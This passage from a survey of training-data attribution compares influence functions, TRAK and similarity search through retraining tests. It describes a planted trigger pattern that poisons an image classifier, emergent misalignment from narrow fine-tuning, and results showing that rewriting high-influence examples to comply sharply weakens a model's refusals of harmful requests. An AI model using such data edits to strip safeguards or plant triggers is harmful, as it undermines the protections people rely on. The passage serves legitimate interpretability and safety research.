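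Park and colleagues call inspecting the top-ranked examples a useful sanity check but a subjective and unreliable test. They compared it with a removal test on networks trained to match images with their captions, using the CLIP method and the captioned photographs in MS COCO. For each captioned image used as a query, they compared TRAK's top examples with the query's nearest neighbours, the training pairs that the network represents most similarly to it.

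TRAK's top examples could look quite different from the query's nearest neighbours. One query's nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear to which TRAK gave a negative score, meaning that this example made it harder for the model to match the query's image and caption. Another query showed giraffes, but its caption did not mention them. Its nearest neighbours all showed giraffes. TRAK's top examples did not, but their captions contained the phrase "a couple of animals". Most people would probably find the nearest neighbours more convincing.

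Park and colleagues tested each method by removing the 400 training examples it ranked highest for a query, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retraining the network ten times. They then measured the cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, between the network's representations of the query's image and caption. Removing TRAK's examples lowered the similarity by an average of 0.36 over 100 queries, while removing the nearest neighbours lowered it by only 0.11. Removing TracIn's examples had no significant effect.

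This is strong evidence that TRAK's lists were more faithful, and that even similarity as measured by the network itself is a poor guide to which training examples led it to learn a caption. But the evidence applies to each list of 400 as a whole, so many individual examples on a list may have had no effect, and their order may be wrong.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

Language models allow a similar comparison, because researchers can label which training texts state a given fact. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on the FTRACE-TREX benchmark, whose short texts carry such labels. They then asked it about facts it had learned only during fine-tuning.

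They first measured how well each method retrieved the labelled texts, using the mean reciprocal rank. This is 1 if a labelled text always comes first, and a query whose highest-ranked labelled text comes fourth contributes 0.25 to the mean. BM25, the keyword search, scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. By this measure, keyword search is the best of the three for finding where a model learned a fact.

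The removal test gave the opposite result. Park and colleagues removed the texts each method ranked highest, fine-tuned the model again, and averaged the results over 50 questions and eight models. Accuracy fell by 34% without TRAK's texts, but by only 10% without those from the keyword search. Removing every text labelled as stating the facts lowered accuracy by 12%.

The last figure is surprising because the remaining texts should not have stated the facts. Park and colleagues suggest that a model may answer a question about the largest pyramid's country by combining a text that places the pyramid in Giza with one that places Giza in Egypt. It could also learn a pattern of words, such as calling people from Korea "Korean" after reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. Labeling errors may also contribute, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

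Park and colleagues therefore distinguish fact tracing, which looks for a text that supports an answer, from behaviour tracing, which looks for the texts that caused it. Keyword search is suited to verifying an answer, but explaining why the model gave it requires behaviour tracing, at which TRAK did much better. The model still answered roughly two-thirds of the questions correctly when trained without the texts TRAK identified, so either other texts had taught it the same facts or TRAK had missed some that mattered.

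### Sets whose removal flips a prediction

Influence estimates can also be used to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal changes a prediction. If removing 20 images and retraining changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the original prediction was brittle. Individual scores can be somewhat wrong, as long as the 20 images have a large effect together. Retraining measures that effect directly, so a changed prediction is informative even if the scores were poor. If the prediction doesn't change, it may depend on more images, or the method may have chosen the wrong ones.

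Park and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, TRAK with 100 trained models identified small sets of this kind about as well as datamodels fitted on 50,000 trained models. This is the most favourable result for TRAK as an explanation of single predictions by image classifiers, because TRAK nearly matched a method that needs far more computation, on a question people might actually ask.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, choose the whole set at once instead of adding up individual scores. They approximate the trained network by a linear model with uncertain parameters, so that its output for a query has a variance. A set $S$ scores highly if removing it would make the output much more uncertain:

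$$\text{information loss}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{variance without } S}{\text{variance with all the data}}$$

Scoring two copies of one photograph together gives them credit that a sum of their individual scores would miss. Suppose the variance is 1 with neither copy, 1/2 with one and 1/3 with both. Removing one copy loses $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 1.5 = 0.20$, while removing both loses $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 3 = 0.55$, more than twice as much. But the formula uses the training labels only through the features that the network has already learned. The score also has no sign, so it does not show whether an image supported a prediction or worked against it.

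Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so Tailor and colleagues add one example at a time. They also derive a related score, information gain, which measures how much a set would reduce the uncertainty if it were the only training data. Adding examples one at a time is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest possible information gain. Another approximation turns each step into a similarity search, which a database can run quickly.

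They tested these scores by removing training examples of the query's own class and retraining. On a quarter of Fashion-MNIST, removing the examples chosen by their methods flipped clearly more predictions than removing those chosen by EK-FAC influence, TRAK or gradient dot products. On CIFAR-10, their methods were only slightly ahead of TRAK. For BERT on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence implies another, EK-FAC influence was usually best when few examples were removed.

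The shares of flipped predictions probably overstate the effect of removing the data. Tailor and colleagues tried several set sizes for each query and stopped as soon as a retrained network misclassified the query. If a new seed alone makes a network misclassify a query 3% of the time, six attempts will produce at least one error about 17% of the time. This affects all the methods alike, so the comparison between them is still fair. But anyone who wants to explain one prediction this way should retrain several times without the chosen set, and several times without a random set of the same size and class.

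### A planted cause

Tailor and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the cause of the network's errors. They added a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 from each class, and relabelled these images as the next class. The trained network then misclassified nearly every test image that carried the pattern. For each such test image, a faithful method should rank the 50 altered training images from the same original class at the top.

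| Method | Share of the 50 images in the top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK, one model | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| EK-FAC influence | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Similarity of last-layer features | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Information gain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |

A plain similarity search found nearly all the altered images, while influence functions missed most of them. EK-FAC looks somewhat better on mean reciprocal rank because it often put at least one altered image near the top of its results. A person who looked at the first few might well have noticed the pattern.

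Two properties of influence functions may explain the failure, though Tailor and colleagues did not test either explanation. The network had learned the pattern almost perfectly, so the altered images probably had very small loss gradients, as do facts that a language model has learned well. The altered images were also redundant, like copies of one photograph. A low score for each could then be correct, but it would be useless to someone who wants to know why the network misreads the pattern.

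This test was close to the best case for a similarity search, because all the altered images shared a conspicuous pattern that the last layer had to represent. The result therefore doesn't show that similarity is a good explanation in general. With CLIP, where the causes were more varied, removing the nearest neighbours had less than a third of the effect of removing TRAK's examples.

### Mislabelled data

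Finding mislabelled data needs less accuracy than any of these uses. Even if every predicted change in loss is wrong, the scores help as long as they rank wrong labels above right ones more often than chance, and a person can check the results. Suppose 600 of 6,000 images are mislabelled and the top fifth of a self-influence ranking contains 80% of them, about what Bae and colleagues found on MNIST. Checking those 1,200 images would find 480 errors, a rate of 40%, compared with 10% for checking images at random.

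For the same reason, success at this task is weak evidence that a method explains predictions well, and cruder estimates have sometimes done better at it than more exact ones. Vitel and Chhabra propose comparing influence methods by the share of planted label errors they detect, instead of by repeated fine-tuning. That seems reasonable for choosing a data-cleaning tool, but it would be a mistake to choose a method for explaining predictions this way, because an image can have a large influence on itself and almost none on the query.

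The benefit of cleaning real data may also be small. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) describes a test on a reward model, which learns to predict which of two texts people prefer. The data are noisy because people often disagree. Retraining without the examples that had harmful influence, as estimated with conjugate gradients, raised accuracy by 1.5%.

### Changing a behaviour by removing data

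Developers who fine-tune a language model on example conversations sometimes find that it has learned an unwanted habit. An obvious remedy is to remove the conversations that caused it. If influence scores explain the habit, they should identify those conversations.

The estimates often fail to explain a model in practice. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) tested many attribution methods on the fine-tuning data of an OLMo model, whose training data are public. It looked at the model's habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering out the data that the methods identified had very little effect on most of these habits.

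The result for bold type is in some doubt, because a reader's quick replication of Rosser and Lee's experiment found that removing bold from the right data did help. The reader's base model also used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment, perhaps because the questions differed. For the other habits, a likely reason for the failure is that thousands of examples teach the same habit, so those that remain are enough to teach it.

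In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether influence functions choose the wrong examples or whether removing those examples is the wrong way to use them. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four models with one to seven billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to estimate how much every fine-tuning example influenced the model's tendency to abstain, measured on 300 questions. They then selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest estimated influence and the 2.5% with the lowest.

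According to the formula, doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples should make a model abstain more, and deleting them should make it abstain less. The effects were weak and unstable, sometimes went the wrong way, and were not reliably better than those of changing random examples. Other weights did not produce the predicted pattern either. Luo and colleagues kept the training data in the same order in every run, so reshuffling can't explain these results.

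They then kept the instructions in the selected examples but rewrote the responses. Replacing the responses with abstentions made all four models abstain more, and replacing them with attempts to answer made them abstain less. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than when they rewrote random examples.

A second experiment tested how the same changes affect refusals of harmful requests in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo2 model. HarmBench and WildGuard test whether a model refuses such requests, and XSTest tests whether it avoids refusing harmless ones. Higher scores are better on all three. "Top" examples are those with the highest estimated influence on refusal.

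| Change | Examples | HarmBench | WildGuard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.516 |
| Double weight | Top | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.536 |
| Double weight | Random | 0.853 | 0.935 | 0.524 |
| Deletion | Top | 0.825 | 0.947 | 0.472 |
| Deletion | Random | 0.806 | 0.921 | 0.600 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Top | 0.859 | 0.952 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.844 | 0.917 | 0.504 |
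| Rewritten to comply | Top | 0.416 | 0.514 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.444 |

Doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly taught refusal made the model refuse slightly less. Rewriting them to comply lowered the HarmBench score by 0.425, about twice as much as rewriting random examples did. Rewriting them to refuse made little difference on HarmBench and WildGuard, but it halved the score on XSTest because the model began refusing harmless requests.

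These results are encouraging for editing a model's behaviour. Influence scores could be used to identify training examples where a new response had an unusually large effect, and Luo and colleagues report that TRAK and other ways of selecting examples worked less well. One alternative, picking the examples that the model represents as most unanswerable, worked about as well as influence scores for teaching the model to answer, but much less well for teaching it to abstain. This may be because many of those examples already contained an abstention.

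These results count against using influence scores as explanations, though. A score is supposed to describe what an example's original response contributed, and the scores mostly failed tests of this. The rewriting experiment shows what the model would have learned from a different response, which doesn't explain where its existing behaviour came from.

Adding up influence scores is also a poor way to pick a small training set. Tailor and colleagues selected the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the highest total scores for 500 queries and trained a new network on them. The network reached 23.2% accuracy with EK-FAC influence and 15.7% with TRAK, compared with 30.8% for a random 1% and 35.3% for information gain. Much of the shortfall came from picking too many images from some classes. Selecting an equal number per class helped considerably, but information gain still did better.

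### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Part of the difficulty may come from using a single answer as the query. An answer that recommends violent revenge also contains ordinary words about identity checks and privacy law, and its gradient depends on all of them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer's loss with a measure of a concept inside the network. They take a direction $v$ in the activations $a(x)$ of one layer, such as a direction that represents an "evil" persona, and compute the influence of each training example on the activation along it:

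$$\mathcal{I}_v(z, x) = -\nabla\left(v^{\top}a(x)\right)^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

A positive value means that extra weight on $z$ strengthens the concept when the model processes $x$.

For the answer about revenge, they grouped the training data by topic and ranked the topics by influence. The top topics included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences under the ordinary influence function, and slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality under Concept Influence. The Concept Influence list is more plausible, but as with the giraffes, only retraining can show whether it is more faithful.

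Kowal and colleagues tested influence scores by retraining models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad in a particular way, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model malicious in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained models less malicious, according to a language model judge. Training only on the highest-scoring 10% to 20% could make them much more malicious than training on everything. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

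Filtering worked here but mostly failed for Rosser and Lee, perhaps because the examples that caused the behaviour here were more concentrated in one part of the data. Half of each dataset was bad by design, and little else in the data taught the same behaviour. By contrast, a habit such as using bold type may come from examples of almost every kind.

A much simpler method was sometimes just as good. The "vector filter" scores a training example by $v^{\top}a(z)$, which measures how strongly the example activates the concept and needs no gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,160 seconds for an ordinary influence function, excluding the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. On OpenAssistant, a set of real conversations, fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its maliciousness score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its score for following instructions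 from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest also gave a score of 67 for following instructions, but a maliciousness score of only 0.8, the best result of any method. These differences in maliciousness are small, however.

One of the four datasets contained wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, which can make a model more malicious without looking malicious themselves. The vector filter sometimes could not find them at all, as one would expect of a similarity search, but the gradient-based methods could. This is probably the best practical reason to compute an influence estimate, because people rarely need help finding training examples that resemble the behavior they cause.

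Some further evidence suggests that the two approaches measure different things. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses influence scores to choose which examples should define a concept when adjusting a model's activations while it runs. It reports that influence and activation similarity rank the examples quite differently, and that weighting by influence controlled toxicity and truthfulness better than existing methods of the same type. But this use needs examples that represent a concept well, whether or not they had any effect in training.

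### What practitioners want

Researchers have seldom asked potential users about these explanations. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed ten people who use or build machine-learning systems, mostly in health care and human resources, and found that none knew of training-data attribution.

Users mainly wanted to know when to trust the system. One doctor was interested in seeing similar training cases but called this "a luxury" that takes time. The same doctor complained that heatmaps over an X-ray show where the problem is but not why it is one lung condition rather than another. Developers spent much of their time on data and blamed data for most failures, so they saw more use for the method than users did, though one thought a single training example was unlikely to be informative in a large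 dataset.

A follow-up survey supports that view. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, showed 31 developers a mock-up of a debugging tool, once with a bird classifier that had made a mistake and once with a credit-scoring model. The developers could ask for one to ten training examples. They chose ten in 64% of cases, and nobody chose fewer than three. Some might have wanted more than ten.

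The developers did not agree on what the scores should measure. Removing examples, changing their labels and giving them extra weight were about equally popular, and the choice usually depended on what the developer already suspected. When the researchers sorted the answers by the kind of attribution they called for, 26 concerned data missing from the training set and 11 concerned removing a group of examples. None concerned leave-one-out influence, the effect of removing a single example, which most of the research tries to estimate.

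The developers also wanted scores reliable enough to act on, and assurance that fixing one error would not create others. The survey recorded preferences but did not test whether the scores helped anyone find the real cause of a mistake. Developers could have liked a plausible but false explanation just as much. A better study would introduce a known fault, give some developers influence scores and others a similarity search, and compare how often each group found the fault.

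### Use by laboratories

The published uses from 2025 and 2026 are mostly research projects in which influence scores help choose data. Concept Influence comes from FAR.AI and EleutherAI, two non-profit laboratories, and part of the work on information loss took place at Spotify. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses influence functions to trace a robot's successes and failures to the human demonstrations it learned from, and the scores then help decide which demonstrations to keep. The experiments include both real robots and simulations.

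Robotics suits the method unusually well. Each demonstration takes a person time to record, the datasets are small enough to score every example, and the robot's success rate after retraining shows whether selecting demonstrations by score helped. As of December 2026, no company seems to have published a case of using influence scores to explain a deployed model's decision to the person affected.

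### Do the scores count as explanations?

The argument for influence functions is that they address a question other methods leave open. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse describes them as a middle way between two approaches. One is to watch what a model does in different situations, but this reveals little about why it does it, and the model might even be deceptive. The other is to reverse-engineer all of its computation, which would reveal much more but is extremely ambitious. Influence functions trace a behaviour back to the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also includes training-data attribution in its survey of ways to understand models.

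The claims can also be tested, at least for models small enough to retrain. When TRAK's lists passed the removal tests on CLIP and fact tracing, they gave information about causes that similarity search and the labelled sources had not.

The argument against their usefulness is that, for most neural networks, the scores don't measure what they are usually said to measure. They are usually introduced as estimates of what would happen if a training example had more or less weight. The post *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out* argues against this description because it holds only under assumptions that deep networks break. Luo and colleagues' reweighting tests support the objection for fine-tuned language models. Even a correct score identifies only a training example, not the feature of it that mattered.

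Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different claims. The claim "These 400 images taught the network to match this caption" is an explanation if removing the images and retraining several times breaks the match, while removing random sets of the same size does not. The ranking that suggested the 400 images is only a hypothesis until someone runs that test. MAGIC's predictions for a short, smooth training run are accurate enough to trust without testing every case. For a large language model that is too expensive to retrain, the top-ranked texts may suggest what to investigate, but a user who is told that they are the reason for an answer cannot know whether that is true.
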